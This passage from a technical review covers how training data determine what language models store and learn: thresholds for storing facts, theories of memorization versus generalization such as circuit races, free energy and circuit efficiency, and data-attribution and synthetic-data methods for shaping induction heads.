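A geometric memory does not always make facts easy to combine. To answer questions like "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" directly, Ravfogel and colleagues' models need either a very wide MLP or embeddings that grow exponentially with the number of steps. In their experiments, direct answers became much less accurate with more steps and relations, while models trained to write out the intermediate answers remained nearly perfect at four steps. The path-star models handled longer chains, probably because all the nodes on a path can share one direction. Random facts have no such regularity, so how much a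 map helps depends on the structure of the data.

### When a model stores no facts at all

Before the form of storage matters, a fact has to be worth storing. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with ordinary web pages. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all chosen at random. After training on 32 billion tokens, small models recalled almost nothing until biographies made up a large share of the data:

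| Model size | Number of biographies | Shares with almost no recall | Recall at higher shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 million | 320,000 | 10% to 25% | Rises steadily above 30% |
| 410 million | 1.28 million | 10% to 30% | About 80% at a share of 40% |

More training barely helped below the threshold. With a 20% share, Gu and colleagues kept training until the 70-million-parameter model had seen each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times, but both still recalled almost nothing. Recall also jumped when they kept the share fixed and increased the model's size. They found similar thresholds in the mixing ratio for models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

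Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds as a competition for capacity. If a model of capacity M has a loss of C + A/M^α on web text, then one more unit of capacity lowers that loss by αA/M^(α+1). Spending the unit on a fact lowers the total loss in proportion to f, the fact's frequency in the training data. When facts are a small part of the mixture, storing one is therefore worthwhile only if:

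f > constant / M^(α+1)

A larger model gains less from devoting extra capacity to web text, so storing rarer facts becomes worthwhile. All the biographies were equally common, so they crossed the threshold together. In a separate test with biographies of different frequencies, the measured exponent was 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28. An exponent of 1.15 means a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer.

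The theory assumes that training makes the best possible use of capacity, which it may not. Real datasets also mix common and rare facts, so total recall should rise more smoothly. But in Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, larger models could generally also reliably recall topics that were less popular on Wikipedia, roughly as the theory predicts.

Both of Gu and colleagues' remedies make each remaining fact more frequent without increasing the total share of factual data:

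- *Random subsampling* discards some of the facts. For the 410-million-parameter model, keeping a random quarter of the biographies raised recall from near zero to 23.5%, and keeping 56% raised it to 39.8%. At 62.5%, each biography was again too rare, and recall fell back to near zero.
- *Compact knowledge mixing* adds short versions, such as a line with only a name, birth date and occupation. In continued training on real Wikipedia biographies, short versions equal to 10% of the original biographies' length quadrupled the number of facts learned. At 30%, the model learned 20 times as many.

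### How wording affects the use of stored facts

A model can store a fact and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* using biographies of 100,000 invented people. They trained GPT-2-style models on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people, then asked about the other half. When each person had a single biography with its sentences in a fixed order, the models could reproduce the text but answered almost no questions correctly. Larger models and longer training did not help.

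Accuracy improved greatly when the pretraining data contained several versions of each biography, with different wording or sentence order. Probes showed that the activations at a person's name then contained nearly all the attributes, much as in Ravfogel and colleagues' superposed embeddings. When the data contained only one version, the information was spread over the other words of the biography, so the model could not retrieve it from the name alone. Varying the biographies of some people also improved accuracy on questions about people whose biographies were not varied.

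The timing of the questions mattered too. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the others, even with one biography per person. With more natural biographies written by a language model, it correctly answered 77.7%.

In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) tested the effect of variety in a smaller setting. They placed 100 facts, each a pair of tokens, into random sequences generated from ten templates, and trained four-layer transformers with 32-dimensional embeddings. During training, each fact appeared in one to nine of the templates, and it was then tested in the others. Each fact and each template was about equally common in all conditions, so only the combinations of facts and templates changed.

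When the position of the fact differed between templates, models trained on each fact in only one or two templates recalled it nearly perfectly in those templates but failed in new ones. When the position was always the same, having few templates only slightly delayed learning. As with shortcuts, then, the kind of variation matters as well as the amount. High variety also slowed learning. After about 3,000 training steps, facts with an intermediate number of templates did best, and those with the most templates caught up only later.

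To locate the failure, Behnia and colleagues took parts from a model trained on varied data, froze them and trained the rest on data with little variety. Transferring only the output layer or only the embeddings did not restore recall in new templates, but transferring both helped. So a solution that generalizes also fits the less varied data, but ordinary training does not find it.

A model can also store the same information more than once when that information is presented in different forms. Howe and Wingate (2026, *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*) trained small language models on the same kind of web text in up to eight artificial "languages", which differed only in the code for each token. A model with 41.9 million parameters took five times as many steps to reach the same loss with eight languages as with one. Giving matching tokens identical embeddings at the start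 removed this slowdown, so a shared solution was possible, but training from an ordinary starting point did not produce it.

Adding translations to the training data often did not help. The models quickly learned to translate but kept separate representations of the languages. In a model with about one billion parameters trained on eight languages, the loss improved only when at least half the data consisted of translated pairs.

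Howe and Wingate found that models trained on both biographies and questions about the same people did worse than models in which the two formats used entirely separate tokens, which suggests that the formats competed for capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing in questions can make biographies usable, but doing so may leave less room for other facts. Howe and Wingate also cite a 2026 study by Calderon and colleagues in which even frontier models could complete many facts in Wikipedia-like text but could not produce them in answer to a question.

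## Why the data favour one strategy over another

Gu and colleagues explain their thresholds for storing facts by limited capacity, since a model leaves out a fact if the space is more useful for something else. Limited capacity could also explain why models generalize when the training data contain many tasks, because a model that can't store them all has to use a general rule. But models often generalize while they still have room to memorize, and some later switch to memorizing on the same data. Researchers have therefore proposed explanations based on how fast each strategy develops, how complex it is, or how large its weights have to be.

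### A race between independent circuits

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, tested the capacity explanation on a simplified version of the labelled-image task. They gave each item on a list one of two labels. Each prompt showed 100 of these items with their labels and then repeated one as the query, so the model could either copy the label from the prompt or recall it from training. The model had one attention layer followed by an MLP. It learned only to recall labels when the list had far fewer than about 10,000 items, and only to copy them when the list had far more.

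Nguyen and Reddy reproduced this switch in a simpler model whose two circuits share no weights. The MLP sees only the query and can only recall, the attention head can only copy, and the model adds their outputs. Two numbers describe the copying circuit: β is how strongly the query attends to its match, and w is how much the copied label counts towards the answer. At the start of training, they grow at roughly these rates:

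dβ/dt = (c/N) × w × e^β

dw/dt = (c/N) × e^β

N is the number of labelled items in the prompt, and c is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. β and w grow slowly at first and then abruptly, because a larger β speeds up the growth of both and a larger w speeds up the growth of β. As the MLP memorizes, c falls from 0.5, which removes the errors that would otherwise drive copying to develop. Recall can therefore hold copying back without taking any of its weights, and copying never appears if the MLP finishes memorizing early enough.

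If the MLP memorizes nothing, copying forms after a time proportional to N × e^(−β₀), where β₀ is the starting value of β. To find how long memorizing takes, Nguyen and Reddy trained MLPs alone on lists of 500 to 50,000 items. The time grew as K^0.7, so a list twice as long took about 1.6 times as long to memorize. Copying develops if it is faster than memorizing, and setting the two times equal gives the threshold:

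K* ∝ N^(1/0.7) ≈ N^1.43

Doubling the number of items in the prompt should therefore multiply the threshold by about 2.7. When Nguyen and Reddy varied the prompt length in the full transformer, they measured an exponent of 1.41.

Limited capacity does not explain this result, because a longer prompt adds nothing to the list the model must store. The MLPs trained alone could also memorize lists of up to 10,000 items almost perfectly, so the transformer began to generalize at about a list size it could still have memorized. Nguyen and Reddy leave open that capacity matters in other networks. According to their theory, copying always develops eventually if the MLP never finishes memorizing, and either the data or the model's size can prevent it from finishing. When item frequencies are Zipfian with an exponent of 1 or less, rare items keep the error high. This fits the 2022 experiments by Stephanie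 Chan and colleagues, in which models learned to use the prompt at exponents of 0 and 1 but not at 2.

The transformer's losses also support the assumption that the two circuits add their outputs. Once copying has formed, the attention head copies some other item's label when a prompt has no match, and that label is wrong half the time. Under this assumption, the loss should be about w/2 on these prompts and about e^(−w) on prompts with a match. The measured losses closely followed this relationship.

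Learning to copy also depended on chance imbalances between the labels in a prompt. If a prompt happens to contain 55 positive labels and 45 negative ones, the query's label is positive with 55% probability. The model gains slightly by favouring the more common label, which pushes w in the right direction. When Nguyen and Reddy put exactly 50 of each label in every prompt, the threshold rose greatly and many runs never learned to copy. Reddy's earlier network also often failed to learn copying when guessing from the prompt no longer helped.

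### A trade-off between fit and complexity

The race between the two circuits explains why copying appears, but this explanation requires a detailed model of both. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) instead predicts a transformer's outputs without using its weights. It treats training as a gradual weighing of evidence between a memorizing strategy, which uses the list of training tasks, and a generalizing strategy, which uses only the distribution those tasks came from. In linear regression, the memorizing strategy is the discrete minimum mean squared error (dMMSE) estimator, and the generalizing strategy is ridge regression.

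Their formula gives the log odds of the memorizing strategy after t training steps:

log odds = γ × t^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔC

ΔL is how much lower the memorizing strategy's average loss is on the training tasks, and ΔC is how much more complex that strategy is. To measure complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each strategy as a short program, compressed the code and its stored data with four standard tools, and took the size of the smallest file. A longer list of tasks makes the memorizing strategy's file larger. ΔC is the difference between the two sizes after raising each to a power β (unrelated to the β in the race) and multiplying by a constant. The exponent α accounts for networks learning less from each further step. The predicted output is the average of the two strategies' outputs, weighted by the odds.

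Suppose that α is 0.5, γ × ΔL is 0.1 and ΔC is 10. These numbers are invented, but they show how the balance shifts:

| Training steps | Evidence for memorizing | Log odds | Weight on memorizing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500 | 5 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 8,100 | 9 | −1 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 12,100 | 11 | 1 | 73% |
| 22,500 | 15 | 5 | 99% |

The simpler strategy is favoured early in training, and memorization, which fits the data better, overtakes it later. If more tasks raised ΔC to 20, the two strategies would be equally favoured at 40,000 steps instead of 10,000. A moderately longer list of tasks can therefore delay memorization far beyond the end of an ordinary training run.

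Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula in three settings: linear regression, a noisier version of Nguyen and Reddy's task, and a game in which the model sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. The transformers were small, with 64-dimensional embeddings and one attention head per layer, and trained on 4 to 4,096 tasks. For each setup, the researchers fitted only α, β and γ, using 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks. The formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the regression outputs and did nearly as well in the other settings. Leaving out any of the three fitted numbers made the predictions worse.

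The fitted penalty for complexity was smaller in models with wider MLPs, and memorization in these models continued up to a larger number of tasks. Raventós and colleagues had also found higher thresholds in larger models.

The measure of complexity is the weakest part of this explanation. In three of the classification setups, transformers strongly tended to memorize when there were few items, even though the compressed files of code for the two strategies were about the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues got a good fit in those setups only after multiplying the size of the generalizing program by five. A strategy that takes a few lines of code may be hard for a transformer to implement, and the compressed size of the code doesn't measure that difficulty.

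The models also departed from the formula late in training. With a constant learning rate (the size of the steps training takes when adjusting the weights), they often did not reach full memorization. Lowering the rate during training sometimes brought them closer to the prediction. In one regression setup, lowering it worked when the rate had first risen over 500 steps, but not when it had risen over 5,000.

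### Whether memorization stops above the threshold

Raventós and colleagues concluded that, above a certain number of tasks, more training only moves a model closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this because that study measured only the distance from ridge regression. They also measured the distance from dMMSE, the memorizing solution, in regression models trained on 256 or 512 tasks, which still generalized after 100,000 steps. Both distances shrank, but the distance from dMMSE shrank faster. By this relative measure, the models kept moving toward memorization even when they seemed to have settled on the general rule.

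These models had not begun to lose the general rule, since their predictions were still getting closer to ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues think the models would eventually lose it, as models trained on 64 tasks did, but that this might take very long training. Raventós and colleagues measured thresholds far above 512 tasks, although their training setup was different. The runs with 256 and 512 tasks may therefore have been below the threshold for their own setup, in which case later memorization would not be surprising.

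The formula allows for something close to a threshold. As the number of tasks grows, the two strategies make increasingly similar predictions, so ΔL shrinks and the time until memorization takes over can approach infinity. In the urn game, Wurgaft and colleagues trained for up to 10 million steps to observe the switch with larger numbers of urns. The last two switches they observed came later than the formula predicted.

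### Free energy and the local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, avoids the problem with compressed programs because it measures a solution's complexity in the network's own weights, by how precisely they have to be set. Around a solution, there is a region of weight settings with loss within a small tolerance ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the *local learning coefficient*.

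For example, a network might have two weights, a and b. If the loss is a² + b², both weights must be close to zero for the loss to be low, and λ is 1. If the loss is a², only a must be close to zero, b can take any value, and λ is 0.5. Reducing the loss tolerance by a factor of 100 shrinks the region of weights within that tolerance by a factor of 100 in the first case and 10 in the second. A lower λ means a simpler solution, because more settings of the weights produce nearly the same result.

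The theory concerns a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all possible weights and updates it after each example. After n examples, the probability near a solution is roughly proportional to e^(−F), where F is the *free energy*:

F = nL + λ log n

L is the solution's average loss per example, and the logarithm is natural. The solution with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. The first term grows much faster than the second, so a simple solution can be the favourite on little data and lose to a more accurate one later. Suppose that a complex solution has a loss that is lower by 0.001 and a λ that is higher by 50:

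| Examples | Advantage from lower loss | Cost of higher λ | Favoured solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 | 576 | Simple |
| 670,000 | 670 | 671 | About even |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 806 | Complex |

The complex solution wins only above roughly 670,000 examples.

Wurgaft and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Carroll and colleagues used this theory to explain why models in the regression task first generalize and later memorize. The two groups started from different assumptions but arrived at similar formulas. Carroll and colleagues could test theirs only qualitatively, because λ depends on the architecture and they could not directly estimate the complexity of the two ideal predictors.

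A neural network is not a Bayesian learner. Gradient training follows a single path through the weights and may never reach the solution with the lowest free energy. Researchers who apply the theory to neural networks assume, but have not proved, that training follows the Bayesian preference. The formula is therefore better evidence about which solution a model should end up with than about when it will get there.

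### When a general circuit becomes cheaper

Grokking also involves a choice between memorized answers and a general rule. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains this choice by the size of the weights each circuit needs. Once a model gets all the training answers right, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, which usually requires larger weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training favours the more *efficient* circuit, which produces the same confidence with smaller weights.

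A memorizing circuit needs larger weights for each example it stores, but a general circuit already handles new examples. There should therefore be a *critical dataset size* at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues tested how weight size depends on dataset size, using addition modulo 113. One-layer transformers trained on random answers, which a model can only memorize, needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while models that relied almost entirely on the general Fourier circuit did not.

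Efficiency alone would make a model generalize straight away, so a delay requires the general circuit to be slower to learn as well. In a simple simulation with two ready-made circuits, Varma and colleagues got delayed generalization only when the general circuit was both slower and more efficient. The simulated model never generalized when the general circuit was less efficient, and there was no delay when the two circuits learned at equal speed.

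Varma and colleagues used the theory to predict *ungrokking*. They trained a model on the whole addition table, then continued training it on only a subset of the table. If the subset was small enough, the model went back to memorizing, and its accuracy on the remaining sums fell to almost zero. This happened even though the model saw only equations it already knew, whereas ordinary forgetting usually occurs when a model learns something new. The subset size at which accuracy collapsed hardly depended on the strength of weight decay, also as predicted, because stronger weight decay affects both circuits.

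Varma and colleagues also looked for models that generalized only partially. They trained 200 models on 1,500 to 2,050 equations each, slightly above their estimate of the critical size, and at least six ended with middling accuracy, a result they call *semi-grokking*. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalizing fully.

However, the critical size depends on where training starts. A model trained from scratch needed about 2,000 equations to reach an accuracy of about 70%, while models that had already generalized could keep that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size "an oversimplified concept". Grokking can also occur without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient training itself favours efficient circuits, but they did not test this.

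### A separate choice for each input

The explanations so far treat the strategy as a property of the whole model, but a model could also recall common items and copy the labels of rare ones. Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, analyse this possibility with a simple formula:

f(x) = α(x) × g(x) + (1 − α(x)) × h(x)

Here g is a table that stores a prediction for each query, and h averages the labels in the prompt, with more weight on the labels of items that resemble the query. The *gate* α(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that can vary by input. The best gate uses whichever predictor has the lower expected error on that input.

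The table's error on an item falls towards the lowest possible value as the item recurs in training. The copying predictor works without any stored examples, but irrelevant labels in the prompt keep its error above zero. Suppose a prompt has eight labels, three of them irrelevant, and the predictor can give a relevant item at most e², or about 7.4, times the weight of an irrelevant one. The irrelevant labels then receive at least 3 / (3 + 5 × 7.4), or about 7.5%, of the total weight, however long the model trains.

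The gate should therefore give more weight to the prompt for rare items and to the table for common ones, which would explain why Zipfian data can produce both abilities. As training continues, the model sees more examples of the rare items too, and the gate switches to the table for one item after another. In-context learning then fades because the model no longer needs it. Bryan Chan and colleagues also show that standard training methods can learn such a gate from the training losses, without access to the test errors.

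Transformers trained on artificial data and on Omniglot characters behaved consistently with the theory. Fine-tuning Gemini Nano 1, a small language model from Google, to memorize certain data could reduce its in-context learning. These tests do not show that a transformer contains the gate described in the theory. But *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes an internal signal that indicates whether the prompt contains useful information, and suggests that this signal may control whether a language model uses the prompt.

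The gate does not explain every case of fading. In the 2023 experiments by Singh and colleagues, copying always gave the right answer, so recall had no obvious advantage in the long run. Bryan Chan and colleagues leave this case unexplained. In their experiments, in-context learning sometimes lasted when both predictors could do equally well.

If the gate can differ for each input, a single model trained on Zipfian data should both copy and recall. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield found almost no models that did both when trained on such data, although a mixture of varied and repetitive data produced many. Training therefore does not always find the best gate for the data.

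### Where the explanations conflict

The explanations locate the threshold in different quantities and give different reasons for the loss of a general strategy:

| Explanation | Threshold | Why a general strategy is lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race | Memorizing takes as long as forming the general circuit | A penalty on the general circuit, once memorizing has made it unnecessary |
| Fit and complexity | The two strategies have equal odds | Evidence for the better-fitting strategy accumulates |
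| Free energy | Lower loss balances higher λ | The number of examples grows |
| Efficiency | Both circuits need equally large weights | The dataset shrinks below the critical size |
| Gate | Recall becomes as accurate as copying for an item | Each item accumulates examples |

Differences between random seeds are the best evidence for a race between copying and memorizing. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 models on a list of 9,666 items, close to the threshold. Most either learned to copy early or had still not done so after about 450,000 steps. The theory predicts this split because the time to form the copying circuit depends exponentially on β₀. A model with a β₀ of −0.5 takes 2.7 times as long to form the circuit as one with a β₀ of 0.5, and by then it may have finished memorizing.

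Wurgaft and colleagues' formula gives the same odds for every seed. When those odds are even, it predicts that each model will blend the two strategies equally, so it cannot explain why some models adopt one strategy and some the other. The free energy formula cannot explain this either, because it compares solutions without accounting for the path that training takes. Varma and colleagues suggest that different seeds produce circuits with different efficiencies, for example because the circuits use different frequencies. Each model would then have its own critical dataset size.

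Gibson and colleagues offer a reason why a small early lead can determine which circuit a model relies on. Suppose a model combines the outputs of two circuits with a single gate that is the same for all inputs. Whichever circuit predicts better at first gets more weight and more of the learning signal, while the other learns more slowly. If the gate adjusts faster than the circuits, the first circuit can become dominant even if the other would eventually have reached a lower loss. This gate tends to leave only one circuit dominant, unlike the gate of Bryan Chan and colleagues.

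The accounts disagree most directly about weight decay. In Nguyen and Reddy's simple model, copying fades only if the copying circuit is penalized, and their transformer lost it when they penalized the attention head more heavily than the MLP. Varma and colleagues expect weight decay to preserve in-context learning, because a general circuit is more efficient on a large dataset. They cite Singh and colleagues, who found that a penalty on all the weights stopped the fading. Both could be right, since penalizing one circuit affects the competition between circuits differently from penalizing all the weights.

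Nguyen and Reddy's assumption that the circuits are independent may also fail in larger models. In the 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, copying and the strategy that replaced it shared a layer, so each could help the other form. A theory in which the circuits interact only by reducing each other's errors leaves out this effect.

Some of the other disagreements disappear because the explanations concern different thresholds. Gibson and colleagues attribute their lower threshold, K₁*, to a race and say the upper one, K₂*, is probably due to limited capacity. Nguyen and Reddy's threshold is like K₁*, because it determines whether a general circuit forms at all. Wurgaft and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues mainly explain the later change from generalizing to memorizing. Gibson and colleagues point to a similar pattern in diffusion models, which generate images and other data. Recent work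 on these models found early generalization, later memorization that depends on dataset size, and a separate limit beyond which memorization no longer occurs.

Varma and colleagues' threshold is measured in training examples rather than tasks, and it applies when a model memorizes before it generalizes. Free energy alone cannot explain that order, because a Bayesian learner should prefer the general rule from the start if it is simpler and fits the data equally well. The delay has to come from how quickly gradient training learns each circuit.

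The disagreement about whether memorization ever stops is harder to resolve. Gibson and colleagues' K₂* implies that it does, but Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has no such limit as long as memorizing would give a lower loss. Training a model for a very long time on far more chains than K₂* could test which is right, but if memorization still did not appear, supporters of the formula could reply that the training was too short.

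Turnbull and Simon found that models memorized later, or not at all, when the task list had lower kurtosis. This poses a different problem for the formula. Their lists all had the same length, so they would compress to files of similar size, and memorizing them would probably lower the loss by a similar amount. The formula would then predict memorization at about the same time for every list, so its measures of loss and complexity seem to miss something about how easily a transformer can learn a particular list.

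## Choosing data to strengthen, suppress or replace a mechanism

The previous section covered theories of which strategy a given dataset produces. Developers usually have the opposite problem of finding data that will produce the strategy they want. Kawata and colleagues solved a version of this problem by deriving the mix of gap lengths that favours an induction head while requiring the least computation, but their solution depends on a complete mathematical description of a one-layer model. For other models, researchers have to measure how the data affect a mechanism. Most of these measurements concern induction heads, which are easy to detect and form early in training.

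### How much repetition an induction head needs

An induction head is useful only if text repeats itself. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, describe the repetition in a text with two numbers:

- *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context.
- *Reliability* is the share of these repeats after which the next token also matches one that came next before.

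In the ten words "the cat sat near the dog while the cat slept", three are repeats (the second and third "the" and the second "cat"), so the frequency is 0.3. Of these three, only the third "the" is followed by a word that also followed an earlier "the", so the reliability is one third.

Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 two-layer models, each with about 50 million parameters, on artificial text with the word-pair statistics of web pages. Each model had a different combination of frequency and reliability. Induction heads formed only if both were high enough, and a fitted curve puts the boundary at:

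reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

| Frequency | Reliability at the boundary |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 16% |

Reliability matters more than the number of repeated pairs. The share of tokens that complete a repeated pair is 9% both when frequency is 0.1 and reliability is 0.9, and when the two values are swapped. Induction heads formed in the first case but not in the second, where copying would have been wrong nine times out of ten.

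By the main measure, repetition alone produced no induction heads when the next token did not depend on the current one, even with repetition frequency and reliability both at 0.9. The skew of the word frequencies mattered only near the boundary between settings where induction heads formed and settings where they did not. At a repetition frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, an induction head formed only in Zipfian data whose words also fell into categories.

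In natural text, Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of passages that contained a repeated pair. A higher share made induction heads strengthen faster and end up stronger, but it had no significant effect on when they began to form. At a share of 30%, none formed. The starting point depended instead on the batch size B (the number of passages per weight update) and the context size C (the number of tokens per passage):

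updates before induction heads appear = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by about 23%, and doubling the context size reduces it by about 35%. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

### Tracing an attention head to its training examples

Averages over a whole dataset don't identify the documents that matter most. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how individual training examples affect a single attention head. They adapted *influence functions*, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Researchers normally use these to study the loss on a test example. Chen and colleagues replaced that loss with f, a measure of how well the head does its job:

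influence of example z = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

- ∇f is the change in the head's weights that raises f fastest. For an induction head, f measures how strongly the head's output favours the correct token in repeated strings of random tokens.
- ∇L(z) is the change that raises the loss on example z fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign.
- H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the training loss, giving less weight to directions in which the loss curves steeply.

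All three terms cover only the weights of the chosen head. Suppose the head has two weights and only the first affects f, so ∇f is (1, 0). Suppose also that the curvature is the same in every direction. An example with a ∇L of (−0.4, 0.1) has an influence of 0.4, so training on it strengthens the head. An example with a ∇L of (0.1, −0.5) changes the weights more, but its influence is −0.1.

An influence score is only an estimate, so Chen and colleagues tested it by retraining Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. They scored every training sample from the period when the head forms, about 800,000 to 1.2 million per model. They either excluded the most influential samples, at most about 10% of the total, or duplicated them. Excluding these samples delayed or weakened the head, and duplicating them made it form faster. The same changes to randomly chosen samples had almost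 no effect. The method also worked for previous-token heads.

However, the treated and untreated models eventually reached similar head scores, so the selected samples mostly changed how fast the head formed. In the smallest model, induction scores kept rising even when Chen and colleagues excluded 95% of the samples during part of this period. Influential samples from early, middle and late in the period all worked when swapped into the same 100 training steps. Induction heads therefore seem to develop from a signal present throughout the data, and no small set of documents is essential.

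Aoyama and colleagues did find lasting differences in strength, but they changed the amount of repetition throughout training. Chen and colleagues intervened only while the heads were forming, and the ordinary data that followed still contained plenty of repetition.

### LaTeX, XML and synthetic templates

The most influential samples were highly repetitive. They included XML files with the same tags around each entry, mathematical text in LaTeX, program code, database records and meaningless strings such as "Aczg" repeated many times. A developer who filtered out such text as low-quality might therefore unintentionally slow the formation of induction heads.

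Repeated pairs do not account for the whole effect. Chen and colleagues built a comparison set that matched the selected samples in repeated pairs and triples of tokens, subject area, and entropy (a measure of unpredictability), but the selected samples still worked better. Frequency and reliability help predict whether induction heads will form, but they do not fully explain which samples help most.

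Chen and colleagues then turned the selected samples into a recipe for new data:

1. They took the 2,000 most influential samples for the 14-million-parameter model.
2. They had a large language model, DeepSeek-V3, describe the structure of these samples as templates, which gave about 900 different ones.
3. They had it write a short program for each template, and used the programs to generate new text.
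4. They inserted 10,000 to 100,000 of the generated samples into training shortly before or during the formation of induction heads.

The table gives the induction head scores at the end of the period studied:

| Model size | Ordinary data | With synthetic data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 million | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 |

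Templates from the smallest model worked better in the largest model than the largest model's own templates, which raised its score only to 0.521. A developer could therefore cut costs by analysing a small model and using the results on a large one. But these scores come from the period of rapid growth, so they again show that the head formed faster, not necessarily that it is stronger in the finished model.

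In the smallest model, the synthetic samples worked better than real influential samples in quantities of up to 50,000, but worse at 100,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that 900 templates become too repetitive at that scale.

### Whether induction heads drive in-context learning

Chen and colleagues also measured in-context learning, using the difference between a model's loss on the 500th token of a text and its average loss on the first 50. A model that makes good use of the preceding text should do better on the later token. This measure improved more slowly when they slowed the formation of induction heads, and faster when they sped it up. They describe this as direct causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but acknowledge that other factors could be involved. For example, repetitive data might improve induction heads and in-context learning separately.

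Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model with little reward for copying. They left a token out of the training loss whenever it completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the context. If a text mentioned "New York" twice, for example, the model's prediction of the second "York" did not count towards the loss. This rule excluded 31.7% of tokens from the loss, although the model could still read them.

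At the end of training, the model trained without repeated pairs had 66% lower accuracy than an ordinary model at continuing repeated random strings. Only one of its 128 attention heads ever scored above 80% on the standard test for induction heads, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. The reduced amount of training signal did not cause this difference, since a model with the same number of tokens excluded at random still copied with 93.5% accuracy after 5,000 steps. At that point, the ordinary model scored 93.7% and the model trained without repeated pairs scored 13.3%.

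Şahin and colleagues then gave the models 34 tasks in which the answer does not normally come from the prompt, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. Some tasks have few possible answers, and the right one can appear among the examples by chance, so they also tested the models on prompts that excluded it.

| Prompts | Ordinary model | Model trained without repeated pairs |
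| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Correct answer excluded from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The second model learned these tasks at about the same time as the ordinary one. It also developed function vector heads, which represent the task as a whole, without the usual sudden growth of induction heads. But during training its score worsened on a loss-difference measure almost identical to the one Chen and colleagues used. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the measure only for tokens that copying could not predict, the two models no longer differed significantly.

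The measure therefore mostly reflects copying. The retraining experiments by Chen and colleagues are good evidence that induction heads help a model exploit repetition, but they don't show that other kinds of in-context learning depend on these heads. The main result of Şahin and colleagues comes from one random seed, though two other runs and a model with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

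Some induction heads still formed when the repeated pairs were excluded. Şahin and colleagues suggest that previous-token heads still form because they have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word, and that later heads can then match on the information they provide. But many of the remaining induction heads attended to the right token without promoting it. Of the ten that scored highest on the standard test, six made the correct token less likely.

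### Working backwards from a mechanism to data

Both methods start from a known mechanism and look for text associated with it. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) proposes a general equation for the problem. It is an attempt at what Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call "learning to write".

Wang and Murfet consider the range of weight settings around a trained model that fit the data nearly as well. For each attention head, they vary only that head's weights within this range and measure the average rise in loss. A *susceptibility* is the rate at which this measurement changes as the training data shift slightly towards a particular example. A large susceptibility means the example strongly affects how tightly the data constrain that head.

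The susceptibilities form a table, χ, with a row for each measurement and a column for each example. For small changes, the table links data to structure:

dμ = χ dh

Here dh lists the changes in how much each example counts, and dμ lists the resulting changes in the measurements. To work backwards, a researcher chooses the wanted dμ and solves for dh:

dh = χ† dμ

Here, χ† is the *pseudoinverse* of χ. If many changes to the data would produce the wanted result, χ† gives the smallest one.

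Suppose that there are two heads and two kinds of example, with these invented susceptibilities:

| | Repeated phrases | Lists of numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Head 2 | 1 | 2 |

The researcher wants to raise the measurement for head 1 by 0.5 without changing the one for head 2. Adding only repeated phrases would change both, so the researcher raises the weight of repeated phrases by 0.2 and lowers the weight of number lists by 0.1. Head 1 then changes by 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, and head 2 by 1 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.

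In principle, then, one can use the equation to limit side effects as well as to produce the wanted change. But it holds only for small changes and, like the free energy formula, strictly applies only to a Bayesian learner.

### Induction heads in a model with three million parameters

Wang and Murfet first applied the method to a two-layer, attention-only language model with three million parameters. Earlier work on this model had found a pattern in the susceptibility table that links repeated phrases in the text to the induction heads. When the goal is to strengthen or weaken that pattern, the equation reduces to changing each token's weight according to how strongly the token shows the pattern.

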